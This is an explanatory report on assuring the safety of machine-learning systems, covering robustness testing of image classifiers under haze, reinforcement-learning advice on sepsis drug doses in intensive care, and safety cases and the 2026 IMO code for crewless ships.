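Engineers can test some conditions with less effort by altering images they already have. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this with haze, blur and changes in contrast. To add haze, they mixed each pixel with a haze colour. At level 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.7 each pixel is 70% haze, and at 1 only haze is visible. For each image, the software searched for the level at which the model first gave a wrong answer.

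They trained six models to read German speed limit signs. On clear images, the best model was right 98.8% of the time and the runner-up 98.4%, but their order reversed once the haze level passed about 0.7. The change in ranking was clearer among the simpler models, where the one that scored best on clear images fell behind others with even a little haze. Another simple model performed fairly well in haze but badly when the contrast changed. Their tests on photographs of animals and vehicles, which Habli and colleagues cite for the effect of haze, also showed that the most accurate models performed worse than the simple ones under heavy blur.

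The networks were small and the images tiny, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it shows how quickly a model gets worse. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch between models. The sensor would need its own safety requirements, since a wrong reading could make the system select the wrong model.

Searching for the haze level at which a model fails can also miss failures at lower levels. For one photograph, testing suggested that the model coped with haze up to a level of 0.365. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every level in a range, found a failure at 0.072. The search had skipped this failure, and the model recovered at higher levels before failing again. But formal verification is slow, and Paterson and colleagues applied it only to some of their simpler models, with 30 images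 for each.

The wildfire team tested its detector on images with no cloud, less than 10% cloud and more than 50% cloud. These tests could reveal a failure in heavy cloud, but not the amount of cloud at which performance starts to fall. Smoke needs testing too, because wildfires produce it. When smoke or cloud was thick, the project's burnt-land model reported damage that wasn't there, and the developers suggested adding a separate smoke and cloud detector.

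## Sepsis treatment advice in intensive care: clinical risk and hospital practice

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's own response to an infection. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, cites an estimate that sepsis causes one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors who treat it rarely know what the best dose would have been, even afterwards, whereas engineers can check a wildfire detector against whether each pixel in a satellite image shows fire.

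Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics. If blood pressure drops, they also give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), the traditional approach is to set a target for average blood pressure, give fluids until they stop helping, and then start vasopressors. But a single target does not suit every patient, and specialists still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

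Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose the series of actions that earns the highest total reward. Such a model usually learns by trial and error, but for sepsis it learns from hospital records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients.

Two projects involving York researchers have examined the safety of this kind of advice. Jia, then a doctoral student at York, used general safety engineering methods and presented the safety argument in GSN. A team from Imperial College London and York applied parts of AMLAS to Imperial's AI Clinician. Both projects predate the BIG Argument, and neither produced an ethics argument.

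### A change of dose as a hazard

Jia started with the hospital workflow. A doctor decides on doses without help, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first, but Jia's order lets researchers measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of looking for more information, by counting how often a doctor replaces a correct dose with a wrong one after seeing the advice.

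Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then looked for hazards using Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which applies prompts such as "omission", "incorrect" and "late" to each step of a process. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between consecutive doses.

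The last hazard is a sharp change between consecutive doses, which a test of one recommendation at a time would miss because both doses can be reasonable on their own. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a patient reacts quickly to a new dose. A sharp rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, while a sharp fall can deprive the organs of blood and lead to kidney failure or a heart attack.

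The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose. Five concern the model's design and training, such as missing information about the patient or an unsuitable reward. The others include a kinked drip line, a nurse's miscalculation, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor who accepts bad advice. Jia derived a safety requirement for the model from this analysis: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice".

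### Retraining the model

Jia adapted a published model trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The records come from Boston teaching hospitals and cover 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour step, the model receives 47 items of information about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and previous treatment, and recommends one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. In training, it received 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not, with smaller adjustments along the way for signs of organ failure and poor circulation.

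The median doses for the five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Jia treated a change of more than 0.75 from one step to the next as hazardous. In practice, this means a jump between no drug and the highest level. Jia then found the largest one-step change for each of 2,160 patients whose records the model had not seen in training:

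| Who chose the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 mcg/kg/min | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Retrained model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

The original model received no reward for changing doses gradually. It may not have learned to do so from the records either, because clinicians make sudden dose changes so rarely that there are few examples of the resulting harm.

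Jia made two changes before retraining. One was to the input features: the model now received the change in dose relative to the previous step, and no longer received the number of the time step. The other was a penalty in the cost function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise:

penalty = λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

The value of λ sets how much the penalty matters. A change of 0.5 adds no penalty, while a change of 0.786 adds 0.036λ.

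Retraining cut the number of patients with a hazardous change by 77.5%, and Jia considers the requirement met. That seems generous, because the retrained model still made such changes for almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did, and the requirement does not define "close" with a number.

The threshold also misses a jump from the lowest active dose to the highest, because that change is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, just under the 0.75 limit. The model receives no penalty for it, and the table does not count it. Jia describes the retrained model's changes as much more reasonable overall, but the published counts group all changes from 0 to 0.75 together.

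Making the model safer cut its apparent advantage over clinicians from 3.74 points to 0.91. These figures are estimates, because no one had treated the patients as the models recommended and Jia had to predict the outcomes using a mathematical model of the records. Jia gives no margin of error, so a lead of 0.91 is weak evidence of any benefit. The experiment shows that retraining made one hazardous behaviour much less common in recorded cases, but not that patients would live longer or suffer less harm.

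The top claim in Jia's GSN argument covers the risks of both fluids and vasopressors, but Jia marks the branches for fluids and for the other five vasopressor hazards as undeveloped.

### Four kinds of unsafe decision

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 patients in the same database. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, could not compare its advice with a correct dose, so they defined four decisions that most experts would consider dangerous. They then counted how often clinicians had made each one when the patient's condition made it possible:

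| Unsafe decision | Recorded moments when it was possible | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

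The team retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. Clinicians had made such decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 moments in the data, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended them at 20,079 moments and the retrained version at 18,929, or 1.9%.

These percentages are low partly because patients were in one of the four situations at only about 158,000 moments, a minority of the total. At those moments, the retrained model's advice was unsafe roughly 12% of the time, compared with 14% for clinicians. Retraining removed less than 6% of the original model's unsafe recommendations, a much smaller improvement than Jia achieved for sudden changes.

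Some of the "unsafe" decisions may have been correct. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The team had tried to exclude patients receiving end-of-life care but expected that some remained in the data. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure. The records often don't include the reason for a decision, so the penalty could teach the model to avoid good treatment.

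Sudden dose changes are not among the four decisions, so a model could do well in this assessment and still have the fault that Jia found. Festor and colleagues also did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. They left AMLAS's deployment testing for later and relied on the original AI Clinician paper for data management.

### Doctors as a safeguard

Both projects rely on a doctor to reject bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

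Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. The figure rises to 92% with the cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. That is a useful safeguard, but doctors neither stopped nor questioned the remaining 8%. The nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to accept the recommendation in one of the unsafe cases, and two junior doctors who had wanted to stop it changed their minds.

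Doctors may do worse on a real ward than in the simulation, which put no time pressure on them and used extreme doses as its unsafe examples. A third of the simulation's recommendations were also unsafe, whereas a real system might give hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, and by then doctors could have stopped checking carefully.

Eye-tracking data from half of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, but did not pay more attention to the explanations on it. Jia's safety argument includes interpretability as one of the barriers against a sudden dose change. The evidence for this barrier is a ranking of the patient features that most influence whether the model recommends a vasopressor at all, which would not explain a sudden jump in dose even to a doctor who read it.

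Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The AI is meant to improve on current practice, so it must sometimes disagree with doctors. If they reject whatever looks unusual, they will prevent some harm but also lose some of the AI's benefit. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Only a trial that measures patients' outcomes could show whether the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

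### Trials and later evidence

No such trial of the AI Clinician appears to have taken place. Imperial planned to test it first in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", with the results hidden from the doctors on duty, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The next step was to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes this as a feasibility study for a large randomised trial. The study would measure technical faults and whether doctors agreed with the advice, but not whether the advice improved survival.

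The bedside study was due to run from February to June 2023. A copy of its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's status as unknown and the entry's last update as February 2023. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the study.

The OVISS study went further on a related question, though it also used recorded data. Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second drug for patients who respond poorly to norepinephrine. They had records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*. The model recommended giving vasopressin earlier and to more patients than doctors had. ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) describes this approach as "associated with" fewer deaths in hospital,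 which is more accurate than CHEST Physician's headline because patients whose treatment matched the model's advice may have differed in other ways that affected their survival.

The finding also supports the decision by Jia's team to leave "early" out of their SHARD prompts, which they made because researchers were still studying whether to give vasopressors sooner. If they had listed early treatment as a hazard, they might have trained the model to avoid something that helps patients.

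*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. It supports using AI as an adviser at this stage, but says unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

### How nurses give the drugs

In Jia's workflow, the doctor decides on a dose and the nurse administers it, but on most wards the nurse has more discretion. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and that the nurse adjusts the doses within a reasonable range to reach it. Jia recognises this too, and includes a nurse's inappropriate adjustment among the 19 causes.

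This difference affects what the 0.75 threshold means. The model works in four-hour steps, but norepinephrine acts within minutes. A nurse who receives a recommendation to go from no drug to the highest dose could increase it gradually over an hour while watching the monitor, or do it all at once. The danger to the patient would differ even though the model's output is the same. A safety case for the whole system would need evidence about how nurses carry out the advice as well as how often the model recommends a large change.

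SHARD is good at finding ways a step can go wrong, but it starts from the intended workflow, whereas the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how people actually work. In FRAM, analysts describe each task by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then look at how normal variation in one task affects the others.

A nurse has to replace a syringe of norepinephrine before it runs out. The written procedure might be to prepare the new syringe just before the change, but a nurse with two unstable patients might prepare it early so that neither has to wait. This usually makes the ward safer. If an AI system then recommends a much higher dose, the current syringe runs out sooner, and the nurse may have to change it while busy with the other patient. A team that studied only the written procedure would treat early preparation as an error and might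 miss this new timing problem.

York's research programme supported a project on medication management that focused on the clinical system rather than the technology. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) included it in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, a review of 22 projects from the programme. They found that only one, ASSIST, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

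The ASSIST project adapted an AI platform for the Welsh Ambulance Service after an earlier pilot in Copenhagen. The platform, made by the company Corti, monitors emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. The team observed and interviewed staff, then organised the findings with the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which covers people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. The team also drew up a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the system. It used the results to recommend how the ambulance service should use the AI.

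The same approach would raise practical questions about sepsis advice, such as whether the nurse can see the screen from the bedside, who responds if the recommendation changes during a shift handover, and whether a junior doctor feels able to disagree with the system's recommendation.

Preston and colleagues conclude that the AI Clinician project could have taken a sociotechnical perspective at several stages of AMLAS. The criticism is fair, since all four of the project's unsafe decisions concern doses and vital signs, and none concerns staffing, handovers or equipment. Habli was an author of both papers, so he is partly criticising his own work. However, Preston and colleagues do not identify a specific hazard that the project missed. The later simulation partly addressed the criticism by studying how doctors respond to advice, though one scripted actor is a limited substitute for a team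 of nurses.

### Manufacturer and hospital

In England, two NHS standards divide responsibility for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which cannot observe every ward that will use its product, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital, which cannot retrain the model. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) note in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* that both standards require a clinical safety case. Jia argues that standards like these assume conventional software and are not well suited to systems that learn from data.

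For a sepsis adviser, the two organisations might divide the evidence about sudden dose changes like this:

| Possible cause | Manufacturer's evidence | Hospital's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends a sharp change | Tests on recorded patients | Shadow-mode results from its own patients |
| System receives another patient's data | Checks built into the software | Tests of the connection to its own records |
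| Doctor accepts bad advice | Simulation with doctors | Training, and senior doctors on call |
| Nurse adjusts the dose too quickly | Clear instructions on how to use the advice | Observation of practice on the ward |

Most of the causes need evidence from both the manufacturer and the hospital, so each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem. For example, the manufacturer might cite the simulation result that doctors stopped or escalated 92% of unsafe recommendations. That result depends on having a senior doctor to ask. Junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations by themselves, and either stopped or sought senior help with 94%. A hospital with no senior doctor available at night could not rely on the 94% figure, and the manufacturer may not know the hospital's rota.

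Laher and colleagues found a similar gap within manufacturers when they asked two companies how their practice compared with AMLAS. One makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other makes software that identifies patients at high risk of needing emergency care. Both measured their models' performance carefully, but neither explicitly traced safety requirements from the whole system down to the model. They tended to treat good performance scores as evidence of safety. The mammography company said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety, though it accepted that the safety of the wider system involved more than the model's scores.

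The second company also runs the service that uses its model, so it has to coordinate with fewer other organisations. The first has to install its software at many screening sites, and it tests the model at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. A sepsis adviser would need something similar, because a model trained on patients in Boston could perform differently in Bradford.

Laher and colleagues judged AMLAS useful for healthcare but recommended extra guidance. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, provides it under five themes:

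- **The whole system.** Manufacturers look for hazards in the entire clinical pathway before they start AMLAS, including human problems such as automation bias. The guidance lists SHARD and FRAM among the suitable methods.
- **Health professionals.** Clinicians help to describe the pathway, set the model's requirements, check its data and test it in practice. For the AI Clinician, they could identify patients whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated on purpose.
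- **Performance and softer requirements.** A high overall score can hide poor results for rare conditions. Some important qualities, such as whether a clinician can interpret the advice, need criteria that are not purely numerical.
- **Data.** Manufacturers set a requirement for data drift, where patients in service come to differ from those in the training data. They also look for bias in historical records, even those from the hospital that will use the model.
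- **Live use.** The manufacturer and the hospital agree on who integrates the model, who monitors it and who manages changes.

The last theme does the most to close the gap between manufacturer and hospital. The guidance recommends asking for clear evidence if a manufacturer says it can integrate and monitor a model without the hospital's help. It also calls for fail-safes and contingency plans in case the model's performance declines.

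But the guidance is written for manufacturers. The University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems* describes a plan to extend AMLAS guidance to adopters such as clinicians, but the published supplement tells them much less about what to do. A hospital still has to work out for itself how many patients to include in a shadow-mode test, or how large a fall in performance should make it switch the system off. It may also change something without realising that the model depends on it. If an intensive care unit adopts a lower blood pressure target, for example, its nurses will give less norepinephrine, and advice based on the old target could then look like a recommendation to increase the dose suddenly.

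## Crewless ships: a safety case beyond the vessel

The safety evidence for a ship with nobody on board might have to come from the shipowner, the company that runs a control room on land, a satellite operator, two ports, the coastguard and several national governments. For a sepsis adviser, by contrast, a hospital and a manufacturer can meet to divide up the evidence.

Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, calls all of this the maritime autonomous infrastructure. It includes the ship, the remote operations centre, the communications links, ports, pilots, emergency services and the people involved in each. Twomey argues that a safety case has to cover the whole infrastructure. For example, a ship in perfect condition can still be dangerous if its operators have had to leave their building.

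The work is a York doctoral thesis completed three months after the BIG Argument appeared. Twomey built a separate framework for shipping rather than filling in the BIG template.

### The work that a crew does

Suppose a circuit breaker trips and cuts the power to a pump. On a conventional ship, an engineer finds the fault, isolates it, repairs it and resets the breaker. If nobody is on board, a remote operator may be able to switch to another power supply but can't replace a burnt cable. A tripped breaker in the operations centre on land can also cause a long delay, because the law there may not let the ship's operators reset it themselves. Twomey therefore treats the time needed to restore a function as part of that function's safety.

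Remote control also creates new hazards. An engineer who boards the ship to repair a pump needs to know that neither someone on land nor the ship's software can start it. If the link fails during the repair, the engineer and the operator may have different ideas about who is in control. A remote operator's illness may also go unnoticed, because operators go home after each shift instead of living together as sailors do.

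Some faults show up only when someone compares data from several places. For example, the ship's camera and the operator's screen may both work correctly while a slow satellite link delays the picture by ten seconds.

Twomey uses the closure of Heathrow Airport on 21 March 2025 to show how people can overestimate the resilience of a large system. Employees believed the airport's power supply was resilient because it had three separate connections to the national grid. But a server room overheated, and staff could no longer connect remotely to some systems. A remote operations centre for crewless ships could have the same weakness.

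### Rules that assume a crew

A conventional cargo ship doesn't need a safety case. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for its construction, equipment and operation. Classification societies, which are independent technical organisations, publish more detailed rules and survey ships against them. If the ship complies, the authorities issue its certificates.

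Twomey calls this kind of checking relatively straightforward, but it can show that a ship is safe only when the rules suit that ship. Existing rules rely on a crew. Fire rules, for example, require fire doors, emergency power for the alarms, regular drills and sailors trained in firefighting. A crewless ship could have excellent doors and alarms but no one to put out a fire.

The classification societies' international association states that their certificates do not guarantee safety, and that the societies do not control how anyone operates or maintains a ship between surveys. The societies also disagree on how many levels of autonomy to define. Lloyd's Register defined seven in 2016, Bureau Veritas five in 2017 and the China Classification Society three in 2018. The Chinese guidelines require a way to release the anchor chain remotely in an emergency, but Twomey points out that they do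 not explain what happens if the ship has lost its connection, which is one situation where a crewless ship might need its anchor.

National authorities differ too in what they require. Norway requires a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. Denmark accepts several methods, and Britain requires a risk assessment without specifying a method. A company that wants to sail between these countries may have to negotiate with each.

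### Twomey's lifecycle model

Twomey's framework centres on a lifecycle model whose stages run from the project's goal to disposal. In between, the team plans the voyage, identifies everyone with a role or an interest in it, analyses hazards, sets safety requirements and defines fallback states. At agreed points, called stage gates, the parties review the risks and decide whether to continue. They also return to earlier stages whenever something important changes.

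Two sets of conditions shape the hazard analysis. Operational conditions describe whether people on board, a remote operator or the ship's own software controls a function. Voyage conditions describe whether the situation is normal, abnormal but foreseeable, or an emergency. Together they make nine combinations, and the same event can be much worse in one than in another. For example, a crew can often manage a foreseeable event such as a sudden loss of main power, but it might become an emergency on a ship with nobody aboard.

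Twomey's first preference is to eliminate a hazard, as in Defence Standard 00-56. If fuel oil leaks on a crewless ship, someone on land has to isolate the leak, ventilate the space and confirm that no explosive gas remains, and the spill stays there until a team can board. A battery-powered ship has no fuel oil to leak, although its batteries have their own hazards.

Twomey counts 41 kinds of stakeholder for a remotely controlled ship and 22 for an autonomous one. Much of the work of the missing 19 passes to the software and its designers, so involving fewer people does not necessarily make the safety case easier.

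The weakest part of the framework is its definition of tolerable risk. Twomey starts from the international definition, which refers to "current values of society", but replaces those values with the requirements of the "relevant stakeholders". Twomey gives the example of two shipowners. One can accept the sinking of a 4.5-metre survey boat because divers could recover it. The other has a 3,500-ton container ship, whose loss may be intolerable because it could pollute a port and block the entrance.

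The example is sensible, but the new definition gives a lot of power to whoever lists the stakeholders. Twomey includes coastal communities and environmental groups, but a less careful company might consult its insurer and the port and forget the people who fish nearby. The BIG Argument protects better against such omissions because its ethics argument requires a team to ask which groups bear the risk and what they get in return.

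### A fire in the operations centre

One of Twomey's four use cases is a fire in a land-based operations centre. The following version is invented but uses Twomey's layers of protection. One centre controls three small battery-powered container ships travelling along a coast at 12 knots. A backup centre in another city has a single desk.

On a conventional ship, the crew respond to a fire alarm themselves and stay aboard unless the master orders them to leave. In an office building, the staff will probably have to evacuate, and they can't return until the emergency services allow it. Even a false alarm could therefore leave three ships without an operator.

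The fire endangers the staff, and it can also leave a ship under way with nobody able to control it. If the backup operator needs 15 minutes to understand the situation, a ship moving at 12 knots travels three nautical miles in that time. That may be harmless in open water, but not at a harbour entrance.

Twomey proposes five layers of protection, as independent of each other as possible. For this fire, they might look like this:

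| Layer | Possible measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent departures from normal operation | Servers and backup batteries in a separate building | A contractor stores flammable material beside the desks |
| 2. Detect and control them | Smoke detectors that also alert the backup centre | The alert uses a cable that the fire has destroyed |
| 3. Activate engineered safety features | Automatic fire suppression and transfer of control | Both centres rely on the same network company |
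| 4. Limit the consequences | Staff evacuate and the ships enter a fallback state | One ship is in a narrow channel and can't safely stop |
| 5. Bring in outside help | Fire service on land, tugs at sea | The nearest tug is several hours away |

How the measures can fail matters as much as the measures themselves. If one damaged cable stops both the alert and the transfer of control, layers 2 and 3 are not independent, and the safety case should not count them as separate protection.

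Transferring control is also difficult because the computers in the first centre may keep running after the staff have left, so the ships could still treat that centre as in charge. One solution is to require operators to confirm every few minutes that they are at their desks. If nobody responds, the ship offers control to the backup centre. The team would have to choose an interval long enough to avoid distracting operators but short enough to limit how long a ship could be unattended.

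The fallback state is a condition the designers choose in advance for a ship that can no longer operate within its limits. The container ships might hold position with their thrusters, drop anchor, or continue slowly to a waiting area. None of these works everywhere; anchoring, for example, needs fairly shallow water, and Twomey notes that some crewless vessels may not have an anchor.

A fallback state also has to last until an operator can take over. Suppose three ships enter this state at once, each with enough battery power to hold position for eight hours, and a single backup operator needs five hours to bring each ship into port. The operator takes over the first ship immediately, but the second waits five hours and the third waits ten, two hours longer than its battery lasts. A second desk and operator would cut the longest wait to five hours. The third ship's safety therefore depends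 on how many desks and operators the office has, which can't be determined by inspecting the ship.

Twomey treats the evacuation of an operations centre as a tolerable event if the staff have good procedures and training. That is reasonable for the staff, but showing that the event is tolerable for the ships requires different evidence, such as unannounced drills at night, trials in which engineers cut the link at sea, and measurements of how long the batteries last in strong currents.

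Twomey considered bow-tie diagrams, which place a dangerous event in the middle with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They help explain a risk to people from different professions. Twomey rejected them as the main method because a team would have to redraw and recheck them every time control, location or jurisdiction changed. This objection is only partly convincing, since a team using layers of protection has to recheck those too. In the example, layer 4 fails in a narrow channel but works a few miles further on.

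### A new case for every voyage

Because conditions change so much, Twomey wants a safety case that is specific to each voyage. The sensible way to build one is to keep standing safety cases for the ship, the operations centre and the communications link, and write a shorter case that draws on them. For the container ships, it might need to support four claims:

- The satellite link covers the whole route with enough capacity.
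- The backup centre has staff for the entire voyage.
- Both ports, and any port the ship might have to divert to, accept it in its planned mode of operation.
- Every stretch of the route has a fallback state that works there.

International guidelines already expect a plan for every voyage, and the master of a conventional ship has to consider weather, visibility and emergencies before leaving. If something changes on the way, the master and crew deal with it. On a crewless ship, some of those judgements have to be made in advance and written down.

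Diversions are the hardest part. If a port closes and its authority sends the ship elsewhere, the new port may ban autonomous ships or require a tug. The voyage case no longer holds, and the ship, already at sea, has to rely on its fallback states until somebody works out whether it can enter.

A ferry that makes 20 crossings a day would need 7,300 safety cases a year, and no regulator could read them all. A regulator could instead approve the standing cases and a set of limits, and leave the operator to check each crossing against them. Twomey suggests research into using AI to evaluate and adapt safety cases during a voyage. That might save time, but the AI's mistakes could endanger a ship, so it would need a safety argument too.

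### Missing inputs for SACE and AMLAS

Twomey accepts that SACE and AMLAS, on which the BIG Argument relies, can be useful for autonomous ships but objects to adopting them unchanged. SACE assumes that "a systems safety process is already in place". AMLAS requires safety requirements for the whole system, including acceptable risk targets, before work on the model can begin. Twomey finds that such safety processes in shipping are fragmented or missing, and that the industry struggles to derive requirements for a ship, an operations centre and a satellite link together.

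For a camera model that detects small boats, for example, engineers can work out the detection distance as they would for a car, but they can't set a limit on how often the model may miss a boat without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose two small boats cross the ship's path on each voyage, and every missed boat leads to a collision. To keep collisions to no more than one in 10,000 voyages, the model can miss at most 1 boat in 20,000. For a target of one in 100 voyages, it can miss 1 in 200. AMLAS offers no way to choose between these requirements. The international collision regulations don't either, because they require ships to proceed at a "safe speed" without giving a number.

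The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is more optimistic. Its *Maritime* reports that several industries, including shipping, are progressively adopting AMLAS and SACE. This is consistent with Twomey, because a company can use AMLAS for one camera model if its own engineers supply the requirements, even if the industry has no agreed process for producing them.

The objection is serious for the BIG Argument, but it does not show that the template's structure is wrong for ships. A team could use one system module for the ship and another for the operations centre. But the team would have to do a lot of work before filling in the template, and the template would not stop them from choosing a conveniently weak risk target at the top, which would make every requirement below it easier to meet.

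The team would also need an argument about how the systems work together. The ship's module might rely on an operator responding within one minute, while the centre's module relies on each operator being able to watch six ships. Each assumption could be well supported on its own, but they could conflict if two of an operator's ships need help at once. Twomey's lifecycle model would be a good way to find such conflicts before the team starts on SACE, so the two frameworks are more useful together than as alternatives.

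### Evidence from experts and practitioners

A panel of external specialists evaluated Twomey's framework for completeness, applicability and rigour. Twomey also presented it at a naval architecture conference in Glasgow, where delegates asked whether it would work for different types of ship and for navies. GE Marine Engine Services reported that an early use of the lifecycle model helped it identify risks where different companies' work met and plan shipyard work with fewer delays.

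This is encouraging evidence that people in the industry can understand and use the model, but it is weak evidence about safety. The thesis describes the reviewers' professional backgrounds but does not identify them, and expert opinion about a framework cannot show how a ship would behave in a real emergency. The GE feedback mostly concerns construction schedules. Nobody appears to have published a voyage-specific safety case for a crewless ship in service.

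Trials have shown that the technology can work. In 2018 Rolls-Royce and the ferry company Finferries demonstrated an autonomous ferry near Turku in Finland. But when Twomey finished the thesis, several of the best-known projects, including Norway's *Yara Birkeland* and Japan's MEGURI 2040, still kept crew on board to comply with the rules. Their records can't show how the ships would perform without a crew, because a sailor who fixes a small fault may prevent a failure that the trial was meant to reveal.

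Experience with other remotely controlled vehicles is mixed. The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone has had several accidents, some because people operated it wrongly. Twomey also finds limited evidence for the common claim that autonomy will make shipping safer. Removing the crew removes the danger to the crew, but it does not necessarily make other ships safer.

People who work on autonomous ships seem to recognise these problems. At a maritime workshop held by the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), participants named safety assurance, regulation, human factors and the business case as the biggest barriers. Their confidence in safety assurance methods was growing, but few were very confident, and many wanted governments to intervene. The University of York gives similar reasons for the industry's slow progress. A workshop run by safety researchers probably attracts people who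 already care about safety, so the ranking of the barriers may not represent the whole industry. The participants' limited confidence is more informative, because they probably knew the available methods well.

### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary and covers cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will first gain experience with it. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

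The IMO does not ask for a safety case by name. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets out an approval process in which the applicant submits several documents:

- a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its limits, its modes of control and its fallback states
- a risk assessment that includes the operations centre
- a summary of which tasks belong to people and which to machines
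- an analysis of where the ship departs from existing rules
- a plan for testing, followed by the results
- a summary of why the ship is equivalent to one that follows the ordinary rules.

The last document comes closest to a safety case, because the applicant has to explain how the evidence demonstrates compliance. An applicant could write it as a full safety argument in GSN, but could also meet the request with a short statement and a set of test reports, leaving the national authority to work out how they fit together. Twomey's proposal is stronger here because it calls for an explicit argument and an independent assessor to challenge it.

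The Code fills some of the gaps that Twomey identified. A team that follows it will have defined operating limits, analysed hazards and planned its tests, which is much of the groundwork for SACE. But the team will still lack a risk target. The IMO wants the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" but gives no number for it, so the engineers with the camera model still have to decide how many boats it may miss.

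To handle changing conditions, the IMO has the national authority approve a set of operating limits in advance, and the ship can make any voyage within them. If the concept of operations changes, the applicant repeats the affected part of the risk assessment. The IMO gives the example of an operations centre adding a second ship. This seems more workable than writing a new safety case for every routine crossing, though a voyage-specific check would still be useful before a ship enters an unfamiliar port.

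The IMO lists RBAT, a risk assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency, among the suitable methods for the risk assessment. Twomey's framework sets out when to analyse hazards and whom to involve but leaves the choice of method to the team, so the team could use RBAT. The results would be evidence in the safety case, but the team would still have to explain why its list of hazards is complete and why the protections it relies on will work when needed.

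For a fire in the operations centre, the IMO's recommendations are close to Twomey's. The failure of a centre should not put a ship in an unsafe state, operators should be able to transfer control during an emergency, and two places should never control a ship at once. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility. A fast evacuation may not allow that time, so a reliable fallback state is essential.

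Some of the Code's provisions are hard to reconcile. Every ship has a human master, who may be on land, but if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too. The Code also expects crewless ships to be able to rescue people from the sea and let them talk to the operations centre. Read literally, the rule about persons on board would require the master to board the ship after a rescue.

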